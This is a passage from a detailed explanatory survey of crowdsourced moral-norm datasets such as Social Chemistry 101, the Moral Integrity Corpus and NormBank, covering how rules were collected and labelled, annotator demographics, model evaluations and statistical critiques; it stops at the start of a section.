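The corpus's 260k distinct rules differ in wording, but some express the same norm, so the corpus contains fewer than 260k distinct norms. A search for words beginning with "smok" finds 451 rules. The paper prints a random sample of nine, including "It's bad to smoke" and "It's bad for your health to smoke cigarettes". The ban on repeating an idea applied only to rules for the same situation, so workers could write the same norm in different words for different situations.

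### Writing rules for chatbot replies

Ziems and colleagues needed replies that someone might object to or approve of, and most chatbot replies are too bland for that. They started with nearly 5 million questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They kept the 217,700 for which both the question and its top Reddit answer contained a word from a dictionary of moral vocabulary and a strongly subjective word. Two chatbots, BlenderBot and DialoGPT, then answered each question, as did GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo was a general language model, so the researchers had it continue a script of a conversation between two named people.

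This produced 653,100 question-and-reply pairs. The researchers discarded replies without moral vocabulary, then trained a classifier to find replies that made sense and had moral content. The classifier was mediocre, with F1 scores between 56 and 72 out of 100, but it reduced the collection to about 93,500 pairs. The annotators worked on a random sample of these, and the finished corpus includes about 38,000.

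Three workers independently wrote one rule each for every pair. The instructions illustrate the right level of detail with a question about a villain who will kill both your parents unless you kill one of them yourself. The chatbot, asked what it would do, replies that it would laugh. "It is wrong to laugh at your parents' death" is an acceptable rule. "It is wrong to be insensitive" is too vague, "It is wrong to laugh like that" makes sense only alongside the conversation, and a rule that repeats the villain's terms is too narrow.

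After labelling the rule, each worker also wrote a revised answer to the question, which had to follow the rule or at least be neutral towards it. One chatbot said it would kill the love of its life for $1 million, and the worker revised this to "No amount of money could convince me to kill my love." Ziems and colleagues wanted future moderation systems to be able to suggest a better reply as well as block a bad one.

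Asking three people for one rule each, rather than one person for several, helps show which rules come readily to mind, because people working separately may write the same one. A single worker who must produce distinct ideas has to search for less obvious ones. However, the workers could search for example rules in Social Chemistry 101, so they were not entirely independent of earlier workers. The examples probably helped them with the format, but may also have made their wording, and even their choice of norms, more like those in the older corpus. A norm that appears in both corpora is therefore weaker evidence that the norm is widespread than it would be if the second group had never seen the first group's work.

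The quality checks were similar to those for Social Chemistry 101. Applicants had to answer at least six of seven test questions correctly, and a researcher then read everything they submitted until they had completed four tasks in a row without a mistake. In the main round, the researcher checked only the rules, assuming that people who write good rules also do the rest of the task well. A total of 186 annotators took part.

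### Training models to write rules

Both teams trained language models on their corpora to write rules for new cases. In Social Chemistry 101, each training example is a situation followed by a rule, and the model learns to predict each next word. Given only a new situation, it then generates a rule. Forbes and colleagues also included the rule's labels in the training text and varied which parts the model had to generate. The same model could therefore generate the labels itself or write a rule to fit labels it was given, such as a rule about fairness.

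They trained on 80% of the situations and tested on situations the model had not seen. There were two simple alternatives to beat. One was a rule picked at random from the corpus, and the other, called retrieval, was a rule written for the most similar situation in the training data. Ziems and colleagues did the same with questions and replies in place of situations. Human judges rated how relevant the rules were:

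| Source of the rule | Social Chemistry 101 (2020), from 1 to 3 | Moral Integrity Corpus (2022), from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random rule | 1.25 | 2.37 |
| Retrieval | 2.00 | 3.65 |
| BART | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GPT-2 | 2.53 | 4.03 |
| T5 | 2.78 | 4.02 |
| Person | Not rated | 4.03 |

T5, a language model from Google, did very well on both corpora for its time. It beat retrieval on Social Chemistry 101, which shows that it did more than copy the nearest example. But training on the corpus alone was not enough for a model to learn about norms. When Forbes and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 that had not first learned from ordinary text, its relevance was 1.37, barely better than random. Most of the knowledge seems to have come from training on ordinary text, and the model learned from the corpus how to express it as rules.

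The results for the Moral Integrity Corpus depend heavily on decoding, the method for choosing words from the model's predictions. The scores in the table are for beam search, which tracks several partial sentences at once and picks the most probable overall. When T5 took the most probable word at each step instead, its score fell to 3.57, slightly below the score for retrieval. Probable sentences also tend to be bland, and judges may find a bland rule relevant because it applies to almost anything. Ziems and colleagues similarly suggest that their models sometimes beat people on fluency and form because the models' more neutral style appeals to more judges.

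The paper also reports that T5 wrote irrelevant rules, with a relevance below 2, nearly 28% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with its average relevance of 4.02. Three judges rated each rule, so if they gave whole numbers, the highest possible average below 2 is 1.67. If 28% of the rules scored that or less, the rest would have to average more than 4.9 out of 5. The 28% may refer to a different decoding method or a different cut-off. The paper also doesn't give a failure rate for rules written by people, so we can't tell whether T5 failed more often than they did.

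### Moving from stories to conversations

Ziems and colleagues also tested whether a GPT-2 model trained on Social Chemistry 101 could write rules for chatbot replies. It did worse than the models trained on their own corpus, and they give four reasons why conversations are harder:

- A reply can combine several moral views. One chatbot supported its country's troops but not the war in Iraq.
- Chatbots break the ordinary conventions of conversation without warning. Asked whether all life is of equal value, one replied that it would enjoy seeing the other person's dog die in a fight with its own.
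- A harmless sentence can be objectionable as an answer. "I discovered how much I love my sister" is sweet until you learn that the question was about the speaker's latest romantic interest.
- Some questions are traps. If someone asks which family member you would kill if you had to, any complete answer breaks a moral rule.

These are plausible, but the experiment does not test them separately, and the gap is smaller than it looks. The transferred model's relevance was 3.68, against 4.03 for GPT-2 trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus. In *The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC)*, the project's code repository, Ziems, Yu and colleagues give the commands they ran, which show that the transferred model chose its words partly at random instead of using beam search. With the same kind of sampling, their own GPT-2 scored 3.66, so on relevance there was no gap at all. (The transferred model was also a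 much larger version of GPT-2, which may have helped it.)

It did clearly worse on form. Judges considered 64% of its rules well formed, compared with 87% for the other model. Its output was also more than three times as long, perhaps because it often failed to stop after the rule. It seems to have been able to identify the relevant norms but not to state them briefly in this new setting.

Later research is more pessimistic about transfer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, on both corpora. They argue that a model does well on a new case mainly when its training data contained similar ones, because moral similarity often has little to do with similar wording. For example, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both concern authority,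 according to the corpus, but share almost no words. The paper scores rules by their similarity to human-written ones, not by their relevance.

The results from 2020 and 2022 are weak evidence of what models can do now. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to write cultural norms, using only 1,290 examples that another model had generated from 610 norms. They then gave its norms to a smaller model answering questions where local customs matter. The smaller model's answers reflected a relevant norm 52.4% of the time without these norms and 76.8% with them. The figure was 84.3% with norms from Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.9% with norms from GPT-5.6 Terra.

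Even the 1,290 examples may have been more than necessary. The same 9-billion-parameter model reached 74.1% without that training, given only three examples in its prompt. On a sample of 50 questions checked by people, it scored slightly higher than the trained version, 75% to 73%. A team that only wants a model that can write rules of thumb no longer needs to collect hundreds of thousands of them. The better reason to pay people to write rules is to find out what those people think, and for that purpose, who they are and what they respond to matter a great deal.

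### What Reddit and the workers leave out

About 60% of the situations in Social Chemistry 101 come from Reddit forums devoted to confessions and quarrels. Norms that nearly everyone follows rarely lead to either, so they are probably underrepresented. Annotators also saw only the titles of the posts, which omit most of the story. Whether "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend" is unkind depends on how ill she is and what she has, which the full post might have explained. ROCStories provides calmer material, but its sentences can be too uneventful to produce an informative norm. For example, "They weren't sure either so he started asking friends" led to the rule that it's okay to ask your friends about something you need to know.

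The Moral Integrity Corpus is further from everyday life because its filters select questions that contain moral vocabulary, which a question about running a blender at 5am might not. Some of the selected questions are about murder and produce rules such as "It is wrong to kill your significant other." Such rules may help keep a chatbot safe, but they would not help it with everyday courtesy.

The workers were a narrow group too. Of the 137 who worked on Social Chemistry 101, 89% were white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. They wrote an average of more than 2,000 rules each, so one person's preoccupations could visibly affect the corpus. Strict vetting improves the rules but makes this problem worse, because fewer people write them. Ziems and colleagues asked workers on the Moral Integrity Corpus about their politics and describe the pool as primarily liberal. A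 quarter leaned conservative, and they wrote 22% of the annotations.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the judgments in Social Chemistry 101 match those of other people. The researchers asked 612 volunteers from many countries to judge 300 items from the corpus, then calculated the correlation between each group's average judgment and the original label (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 for those from African and Islamic countries and 0.45 for Latin Americans. By education, it was 0.74 for people with a college education and 0.56 for those who had not reached high school.

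These differences probably overstate the problem. Santy and colleagues deliberately chose items likely to divide people. They also had over 8,000 judgments from English-speaking countries but only 281 from Latin America. Averages of few judgments are noisier, which lowers the correlation even if the groups have the same views. The correlation was higher for the countries that the researchers class as Confucian (0.75) than for Protestant Europe (0.65), so the differences don't simply separate the West from everyone else. Still, noise is unlikely to explain all of the gap.

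Norms also change. According to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Forbes and colleagues collected their data between November 2019 and May 2020. One example rule in their paper is that it's good to shake hands with your opponent even if you lost. By May 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic had made many people think the opposite, at least for a while.

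### Describing views without prescribing them

Both teams reply that their rules only describe people's views. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America. Ziems and colleagues keep contradictory rules in their data and require users to sign an agreement before downloading it. They think experts should decide separately how to moderate a chatbot, using the rules to understand what different people might object to.

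They add that the corpus may outlast changes in opinion. People's attitudes to smoking marijuana may shift, for example, but the relevant considerations will still be health, personal freedom and the law. This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that the corpus will become outdated, but a weaker one to the criticism that it is American, because people elsewhere may raise considerations that none of the workers thought of, such as the family's honour.

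The instructions make it harder to read the rules as descriptive. Adults explaining the basics of behaviour to a five-year-old usually tell the child what to do rather than report the range of opinion, so the workers wrote in the same way. It is also unclear whose view a rule describes, since a worker could write down their own belief or what they thought their society expected.

The revised answers are even harder to defend as description, because a revision implies that the original reply needed improving. Researchers still use them as correct answers. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning small models on the corpus, including revised replies that each reflect one worker's opinion, to teach the models to correct immoral text.

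### Checks for a new project

A team collecting rules today has a problem that Forbes and colleagues did not have in 2020, which is that the workers may ask a chatbot to write the rules for them. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The most common signs, each reported by 28 of the 44, were a style typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. Style is a poor guide for rules of thumb, because a good one is already short, fluent and generic. Researchers can warn workers or disable pasting, but a determined worker can get around both. (Nine of the survey's own respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.)

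Having models write all the rules would defeat the purpose of recording people's views, but models could help check them. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers labelled texts for tasks from published research. They agreed with the human coders less often than language models did, although the researchers had disabled copying and pasting and screened for bots. This suggests that a model might be at least as good as a crowdworker at deciding whether a sentence contains a judgment and an action, although the study did not involve writing norms.

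A new project could run most of these checks on a few hundred situations before paying for the rest:

1. Show each rule to someone who has not seen the situation and ask what it tells people to do. If they cannot say, the rule is not self-contained.
2. Try the rule on several other situations. If it fits nearly all of them, it is too vague, and if it fits only the original, it is too narrow. Zhang and colleagues' method of writing three versions of a scenario, in which someone follows the norm, breaks it or has not yet acted, is a good source of test cases.
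3. Count repeated norms by meaning, across the whole corpus and not only within a situation.
4. Count the situations from each source, and include some in which nobody has done anything wrong.
5. Ask people of different ages, politics and backgrounds to write rules for the same situations. If their rules differ a lot, recruit more widely and limit how many rules each person can write.
6. Record whether each rule states the writer's own view or what they think others expect, and publish anonymous details about the writers. The public version of Social Chemistry 101 lacks these, so Galarnyk and colleagues had to ask its creators for them.
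7. Measure how long each rule takes to write, and compare the rules with what popular chatbots produce from the same instructions.
8. When testing a model, exclude some writers from the training data as well as some situations, since the model could otherwise score well by imitating their style. Have judges rate human-written rules on the same scale, use one decoding method throughout, and report how many rules were irrelevant as well as the average.

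## Labelling rules with attributes

The sentence "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" does not state how serious the offence is, how many people would agree, or which moral concern is involved. Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus therefore add attributes, which are labels that annotators chose mostly from fixed lists. Both corpora also keep the sentences, so users can work with the labels without losing the difference between "rude" and "wrong".

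Researchers can use labels to filter a dataset. For *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) needed everyday scenarios in which somebody breaks a norm. They took about 90 situations from Social Chemistry 101 for each of five moral foundations, keeping only those where the rule condemned the action and was aimed at the person doing it. Labels also let users steer a model, for example by asking it for a rule about fairness that nearly everyone would accept, and let researchers compare large collections of text.

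Attributes can also be used to weight rules, since some matter more than others. For one graph, Forbes and colleagues multiplied each judgment, scored from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), by anticipated agreement, scored from 0 to 4. An action that everybody condemns gets −8 and one that everybody praises gets 8. They offer this only as an illustration, and it would be a poor formula for anything more, because "Murdering people is great", which almost nobody accepts, would score 2 × 0 = 0, the same as a neutral action such as wearing clothes.

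### Two labelling schemes

In Social Chemistry 101, the person who labelled a rule was usually not the person who wrote it. Grounding attributes connect the rule to its situation by recording who should follow it and who is acting. Social attributes describe the expectation itself. Suppose the situation is "My flatmate runs a blender at 5am". The answers in the last column are illustrative and do not come from the corpus:

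| Attribute | Type | Choices | Blender rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should heed the rule | Grounding | Anyone in the situation | The flatmate |
| Who the action concerns most | Grounding | Anyone in the situation | The flatmate |
| Whether that person is doing it | Grounding | Five, from "explicitly not" to "explicit" | Explicit |
| Agreement with the rule | Social | <1%, 5–25%, 50%, 75–90%, >90% | 75–90% |
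| Agreement with the judgment of the action | Social | The same five | 75–90% |
| Cultural pressure | Social | Five, from "strong pressure against" to "strong pressure for" | Pressure against |
| Legality | Social | Illegal, tolerated, legal | Legal |
| Social judgment | Social | Five, from "very bad" to "very good" | Bad |
| Moral foundations | Social | Any of five, or none | Care |
| Category | Social | Morality, social norms, advice, "it is what it is" | Social norms |
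| Agency | Social | Something you do, something that happens to you | Something you do |

The paper counts 12 attributes, so the twelfth is presumably the action, which annotators write out themselves ("running a blender at 5am").

The labels differ in whose view they record. For social judgment, annotators had to report what the rule's writer meant, even if they disagreed, though they could signal this by choosing a low level of anticipated agreement. For cultural pressure, they reported what they or people they knew felt, and for legality, they considered the law where they lived. An annotator whose town has a noise ordinance might therefore label the blender "tolerated", which means that it is illegal but the law is rarely enforced.

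Judgment and pressure can also differ. Forbes and colleagues found actions that annotators labelled good or bad but felt no pressure about, as well as morally neutral actions that carried strong pressure.

Ziems and colleagues used only four attributes for the Moral Integrity Corpus, and each worker labelled their own rule. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether 5am is too early to make a smoothie, and it replies that it uses its blender at that time every day. A worker who wrote the blender rule in response might label it like this:

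| Attribute | Choices | Blender rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reply alignment | The reply agrees with the rule, disagrees or neither | Disagrees |
| Global consensus | <1%, 5–25%, 50%, 75–90%, >99% | 75–90% |
| Violation severity | 1 (fine), 2 (unwise), 3 (bad), 4 (horrible), 5 (worst) | 2 |
| Moral foundations | Any of six, or none | Care, authority |

Severity, which Social Chemistry 101 lacks, measures how bad it is to break a rule, whereas social judgment rates the action itself. The writer of "It is good to be involved in a community of faith" praised the action but gave the rule a severity of 1, meaning that staying away is fine. The label "good" alone would not distinguish this rule from one about feeding your children. Severity could also help a program choose between conflicting rules.

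The two corpora use the same names for moral foundations but sometimes define them differently. In Social Chemistry 101, authority means deference to tradition or legitimate authority, which hardly applies to the blender example. The Moral Integrity Corpus instructions extend it to respect for privacy, peace and order, so the second table includes it. Merging the corpora would therefore mix authority labels that have different definitions.

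### When a classifier beats people

Annotators often disagree about these labels, as the intraclass correlations of 0.42 to 0.72 in the Moral Integrity Corpus indicate. Ziems and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the labels and compared them with people. The people were presumably the new annotators who labelled the rules in a separate task, without seeing the conversations. The best classifier used ALBERT, a small language model from Google:

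| Label | Measure | ALBERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation severity | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Global consensus | Correlation | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Care | F1, out of 100 | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| Fairness | F1, out of 100 | 59.6 | 35.1 |
| Sanctity | F1, out of 100 | 40.8 | 30.8 |
| Reply alignment | F1, out of 100 | 76.0 | 82.9 |

The task was to predict one worker's opinion of severity. A classifier trained on thousands of labels can learn what workers typically say, which predicts any one worker's answer better than another person's opinion does. ALBERT's advantage over people therefore does not mean that it understood severity better.

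A simple model shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose each label is the sum of the average opinion about the rule and a personal deviation that is independent across annotators. If two annotators' labels correlate at ρ, a perfect prediction of the average opinion correlates with one annotator's label at √ρ. For severity, ρ is 0.30 and √ρ is 0.55. For consensus, ρ is 0.17 and √ρ is 0.41. ALBERT's scores of 0.59 and 0.44 are close to these values, so it could have outscored people by predicting only the average opinion.

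The scores are slightly higher than the model allows, perhaps because the new annotators were at a disadvantage, not having seen the conversation. ALBERT may also have picked up individual workers' habits from their wording, since 186 people wrote all the rules. For consensus, the classifier also had an easier task because the researchers merged the three lowest levels into one.

The exception is reply alignment, where people did better than the classifier. This fits the explanation, because judging whether a reply contradicts a rule depends mostly on reading both carefully and less on personal opinion.

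Averaging several people's answers makes labels more reliable. If a single label has reliability ρ, the average of k labels has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.30, three annotators give 0.56, and it takes 10 to reach 0.8. Labels for consensus need 20 annotators to reach 0.8. Most rules in Social Chemistry 101 have labels from only one annotator, so its users can trust patterns across thousands of rules much more than the label on any particular rule.

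Averages, however, hide unusual views, and so do models that predict those averages. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, including two from Social Chemistry 101. Most were designed to predict each person's ratings rather than an average, yet they still did worse for people who often disagreed with others. The effect was modest. For an annotator whose level of disagreement was one standard deviation above average, the mean squared error was higher by 2.5% of the largest possible error. The number of labels a person had provided made no significant difference, so collecting more data from people who often disagree may not solve the problem.

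### Why a random rule can score 0.84

The random rules that Forbes and colleagues used for comparison had an average relevance of only 1.25 out of 3, yet they scored 0.84 on moral foundations, as high as nearly any trained model. Relevance depends on whether a rule suits the new situation, while the foundation score depends on whether it suits its own labels, which a person chose for each random rule. For example, "It's rude to walk away from your boss" is irrelevant to a story about a barking dog, but it still concerns authority.

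The random rules therefore indicate how well one person's labels match another's. To see how much of the match is due to chance, we can look at the researchers' harder test, which fixed the labels in advance and asked for a rule to fit them. A random rule was again one of the alternatives, apparently chosen without regard to the labels. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, was the most consistent of the trained models at following them:

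| Attribute | Random rule, its own labels | Random rule, fixed labels | GPT-2 XL, fixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Legality | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement with the rule | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Social judgment | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Cultural pressure | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Whether the person is doing it | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

A rule with the wrong labels still scored 0.75 on moral foundations, so most of the 0.84 is weak evidence that the labels are right. This is probably because the score gives credit for foundations that are absent. If one rule concerns only care and another only loyalty, their labels match on three of the five foundations, because neither rule involves fairness, authority or sanctity. The legality score has a similar problem because most everyday actions are legal.

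The social judgment score of 0.57 is lower but more informative, since the wrong labels scored only 0.27. GPT-2 XL did nearly as well as rules with their own labels, so it could evidently write a critical or approving rule on request. For agreement with the rule, it did slightly worse than a random rule. People's own labels beat the wrong ones by only 0.07 on this attribute, so the model had little to learn.

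The label in the last row has the opposite problem. It records whether someone is doing the action, which depends on the situation, so it is useless when the rule is applied to a different situation.

### Anticipated and measured agreement

Both corpora record annotators' estimates of how many people would agree with a rule. These estimates are useful because a social norm depends partly on what people believe about one another. But they are weak evidence of actual agreement, since people often overestimate how widely others share their opinions, as Galarnyk and colleagues point out. It is also unclear whose agreement is being estimated. Social Chemistry 101 asks about "people", while the Moral Integrity Corpus asks about people globally, although its annotators all lived in the United States.

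Forbes and colleagues collected 50 ratings for each of 400 rules, and Galarnyk and colleagues analysed these ratings in 2025. These annotators were also guessing other people's opinions, so the ratings are not a poll of their own views. Their answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032, which means they agreed no more than they would have by chance.

The rest of the corpus would almost certainly have a higher alpha, because the 400 rules were, as Lowmanstone and colleagues explain, ones on which the first five annotators had disagreed strongly. This selection excluded rules that nearly everyone rates alike, such as a rule against deliberately hurting your pets.

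Galarnyk and colleagues gave the same rules to 11 language models from 2023 and 2024. The models agreed with each other slightly more than people did, with an alpha of 0.109 to 0.155 depending on the prompt. The researchers then compared each model's answers with the most common answer in various groups of annotators. Nine models were closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and eight to those earning $75,000 to $100,000. The researchers conclude that models reflect the norms of younger, wealthier people.

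The evidence for this is thin. The income group contained only 15 people, and the other three models were closest to people earning less than $30,000. Matching a group's guesses about public opinion is different from sharing its values. The results also depended on the prompt. Adding a short description of each option increased Llama-3.1-8B's distance from the typical human answer from less than one step to about two and a half on the five-step scale.

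Annotators can agree on how many people accept a rule even when people disagree about the rule itself. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) used the spread of five annotators' guesses about acceptance as one measure of disagreement. But Social Chemistry 101 gives "It's okay to have an abortion" as an example of a rule that about 50% of people accept. If all five annotators chose 50%, the spread would be zero, even though their guesses would mean that people are evenly split over the rule.

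To measure agreement, researchers have to ask people for their own views. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used a survey that asked 2,046 people, nearly all American, whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most people would. The survey covered 4,407 statements, mostly general claims rather than rules of thumb. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 86% agreed and 95% thought most people would, so at least some respondents must have disagreed with the statement while correctly predicting that most people would agree.

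The survey shows whether people can identify the majority view, but not whether they can estimate how large the majority is, as annotators for the corpora must. Someone who thinks 60% of people agree and someone who thinks 99% do would both say that most people agree, so the gap between 86% and 95% does not show that people overestimated agreement.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the answers to score how far each statement was common sense, meaning that people agreed about it and knew that they did. They calculated the same score from each of 35 language models' answers. The best model's scores correlated at 0.43 with the human scores, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample, so asking a model is not yet a good substitute for a survey.

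People's public statements can also mislead anyone guessing their private views. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) had language models in simulated groups discuss a policy that 80% of the group privately opposed. Many went along with it in the discussion. Afterwards, opponents of the policy estimated private opposition at 66% when played by GPT-4o-mini, 49% when played by GPT-4o and 42% when played by Kimi-K2.7. The more a model conformed, the lower its estimate. A model that learns about norms from what people write online could similarly misjudge views that people keep private, though this experiment did not test that.

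A new corpus could avoid much of this confusion by asking annotators whether they agree with a rule and what percentage of people in a named country they think would agree. Researchers could then check these estimates against the agreement that annotators actually reported.

### Expectations about punishment

Neither scheme records what people expect to happen when someone breaks a rule. Violation severity comes closest, but a serious breach may go unpunished, especially among strangers. Rai and colleagues studied these second-order expectations using the 450 scenarios they had filtered from Social Chemistry 101. They asked 871 Americans and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, how people close to the offender, more distant acquaintances and strangers would and should react.

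People expected those close to the offender to do nothing in 22% of cases, acquaintances in 38% and strangers in 60%. The models predicted too much punishment, especially gossip and verbal confrontation, and their predictions became less accurate as social distance increased. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint. Rai and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from text in which outrage is more common than tolerance.

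Here too, the human answers are expectations rather than observations of behaviour. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how often others enforce norms. If so, people enforce norms even less often than the participants expected, and the models are further from real behaviour than the comparison suggests.

The study also provides a rough check on the corpus's labels. Every scenario came with a rule that condemned the behaviour, but the new participants rated only 78% of the scenarios as socially inappropriate and 73% as morally wrong. This may be partly because a rule can condemn a type of action without condemning every instance of it. Even so, a negative label in Social Chemistry 101 does not guarantee that most people would object.

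### Labelling 50,000 headlines

Forbes and colleagues tried out their attributes on political news. They took 50,000 headlines from 2018, had GPT-2 XL write a rule and labels for each, and checked whether the labels varied with the news source's politics and reliability. Both came from ratings on five-point scales. For political leaning, a negative correlation means that a label was more common in left-leaning sources:

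| Label | Correlation with political leaning |
|---|---|
| Morality, as the rule's category | −0.069 |
| Fairness | −0.050 |
| Care | −0.033 |
| Authority | Not significant |
| Sanctity | 0.014 |
| Loyalty | 0.026 |

The directions of these correlations match earlier findings that liberals emphasise fairness and care while conservatives give more weight to loyalty and sanctity. The researchers say the results strongly support those findings, but the correlations are tiny. The share of variation a correlation accounts for is its square, which is less than 0.5% for the largest of these and 0.02% for sanctity. They are statistically significant because, with 50,000 headlines, even a correlation of about 0.01 can be. Authority, which the same research associates with conservatives, showed no significant difference. The correlations with reliability were smaller still, at most 0.033, with more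 reliable sources prompting slightly more advice and less moralising.

Random errors in the labels could have weakened correlations and made real differences look smaller. But some errors may not have been random, because left-leaning and right-leaning sources cover different subjects, and GPT-2 XL may have associated certain subjects with certain foundations whatever the headline's point of view. It had also learned its rules from a small group of mostly white American workers, so the labels describe how those workers might have reacted to a headline, and the source's own readers may have reacted differently. A researcher could use this method to find patterns worth investigating, but would need people from across the political spectrum to label a sample of the headlines before drawing conclusions about the news.

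## Tying a norm to its context

Labels such as severity and anticipated agreement describe a rule but do not record the circumstances in which it holds. A rule written as a self-contained sentence usually omits them too, so the reader has to assume typical ones. The writer of the blender rule was probably thinking of a home, not an airport café, and saw no need to say so.

Models trained on such rules tend to reflect the same assumption. Ziems and colleagues, who built NormBank, found that Delphi gave negative judgments of breathing heavily, yelling and clenching your fists, and asking someone about their sex life. NormBank includes a context in which each is acceptable. Athletes can breathe heavily while running on a track, guests on a roller coaster can yell and clench their fists, and doctors can ask about a patient's sex life during a routine check-up.

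NormBank collected cases like these by reversing the usual procedure. Annotators for Social Chemistry 101 read about a situation and wrote the norms. NormBank's annotators received a setting and a behaviour, such as asking for a toothbrush at a dentist's office, and described the circumstances in which that behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Because they had to fill in all three, they looked for details that would change the verdict, which people rarely do when they write a rule for a story.

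### The parts of a scene

Annotators described the circumstances using a scheme called SCENE (Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette), in which each condition is a constraint. The scheme draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 compared social life to theatre. People play roles in front of an audience, which judges whether their behaviour suits the part. A customer in a restaurant can sit at a table and wait for food, but a waiter who did so would be out of character.

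| Part | What it covers | Number in the scheme | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | The kind of place | 129 | Restaurant |
| Environment | Time, weather, noise, crowding, country, formal restrictions | 404 | Night, not crowded |
| Role | The part a person plays there | 928 | Customer, server |
| Attribute | A lasting or temporary property of a person | 578 | Adult |
| Behaviour | What people are doing | About 113 per setting | Drinking alcohol, going on a date |

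GPT-3 supplied the roles by completing phrases such as "Some roles at a casino:". The researchers also prompted it for behaviours that would be unexpected in a place, because ordinary behaviours would have produced mostly obvious norms. Annotators could add anything that was missing, and their suggestions led to a category for formal restrictions, such as adults-only admission. Annotators had to type their own values most often for constraints about what else a person was doing at the time (59%) and least often for roles (9%).

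### Joining constraints with AND and OR

A constraint has a subject, a relation and a value, as in "the person's role is dentist" or "the temperature is not freezing". Constraints joined by AND must all hold. In one entry, smoking a cigar in a limousine is okay if the smoker is an adult AND the other person is not a young child AND the other person isn't bothered by smoke AND the limousine's rules do not forbid it. OR separates alternative sets of constraints. An illustrative entry for the blender, with a kitchen as the setting, might be:

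- Unexpected if (the time is early morning AND another person is sleeping) OR (another person is on the phone).

This form can express any combination of true-or-false conditions, but people easily confuse AND with OR. Two of the six questions in the qualification test therefore concerned eating shrimp in a restaurant. Both included the premise that Judaism, Hinduism, veganism and vegetarianism all rule out shellfish. It was a mistake to write that eating shrimp is unexpected if the person is Jewish AND Hindu AND vegan AND vegetarian, because almost nobody is all four; the conditions should be joined with OR. But eating shrimp is okay if the person is not Jewish AND not Hindu AND not vegan AND not vegetarian, because ¬(A ∨ B) is equivalent to ¬A ∧ ¬B.

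### The waiter's soda and non-monotonic inference

Ziems and colleagues give an example that shows why the combination matters:

- It is typically okay for a waiter to drink soda.
- It is typically okay to drink soda while working.
- It is not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working.

In most logical systems, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. The encyclopedia article *Non-monotonic inference* (2005) calls this property monotonicity. Non-monotonic inference lacks it, so new information can cancel a conclusion even though every earlier premise remains true. Defeasible norms require this kind of inference. If all you know is that someone is a waiter, you can conclude that they may drink soda. If you then learn that they are working, you have to withdraw that conclusion, although they are still a waiter.

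This is probably because people fill in whatever a description omits. "A waiter drinking soda" suggests somebody on a break, and "drinking soda while working" suggests somebody at a desk. Both of those seem fine, but "a waiter drinking soda while working" rules them both out.

The verdict on a combination therefore can't be calculated from the verdicts on its parts. It is okay for a programmer to drink soda, okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a programmer to drink soda while working. The parts have the same verdicts as in the waiter example, but the combination has a different one, so no formula that uses only the parts' verdicts could be right in both cases. A program also needs information about waiters at work, for instance that customers are watching.

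Listing every combination is not a solution either. Even without considering roles, there are nearly 11 million ways to choose three of the 404 environmental constraints for a single behaviour, although many of these combinations would be contradictory. Formal logics that allow exceptions still need somebody to supply the exceptions, and NormBank can supply only a sample. Its value depends on whether models can learn from that sample to judge other combinations.

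### How well models learn from it

NormBank's 155k norms have an average of 2.63 constraints each, and a set of constraints that hold at the same time counts as a situation. Ziems and colleagues first had models predict a norm's label from its setting, behaviour and constraints. RoBERTa, a small language model from Facebook, did best, with an F1 of 72.1 out of 100. None of the setting-behaviour pairs in the test appeared in the training data, so RoBERTa must have learned something more general than individual labels.

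They then tried the reverse, giving models a setting, a behaviour and a label, and having them write the constraints. In this test, judges accepted 61% of situations from the prompted GPT-3 (davinci-003), 46% from the best fine-tuned model (BART) and 55% from people. The differences between these scores may be partly due to chance. The paper mentions 300 test items per model, but the fine-tuned models' scores for correctness are all even whole numbers, which suggests that judges rated only 50 situations for each. With 50 situations, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

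Judges found none of BART's situations self-contradictory, compared with 5% of davinci-003's. But BART used fewer constraints (1.62 on average, versus 2.34 for davinci-003), and a situation with only one constraint has no other constraint to contradict.

### Why judges accepted only 55% of the human entries

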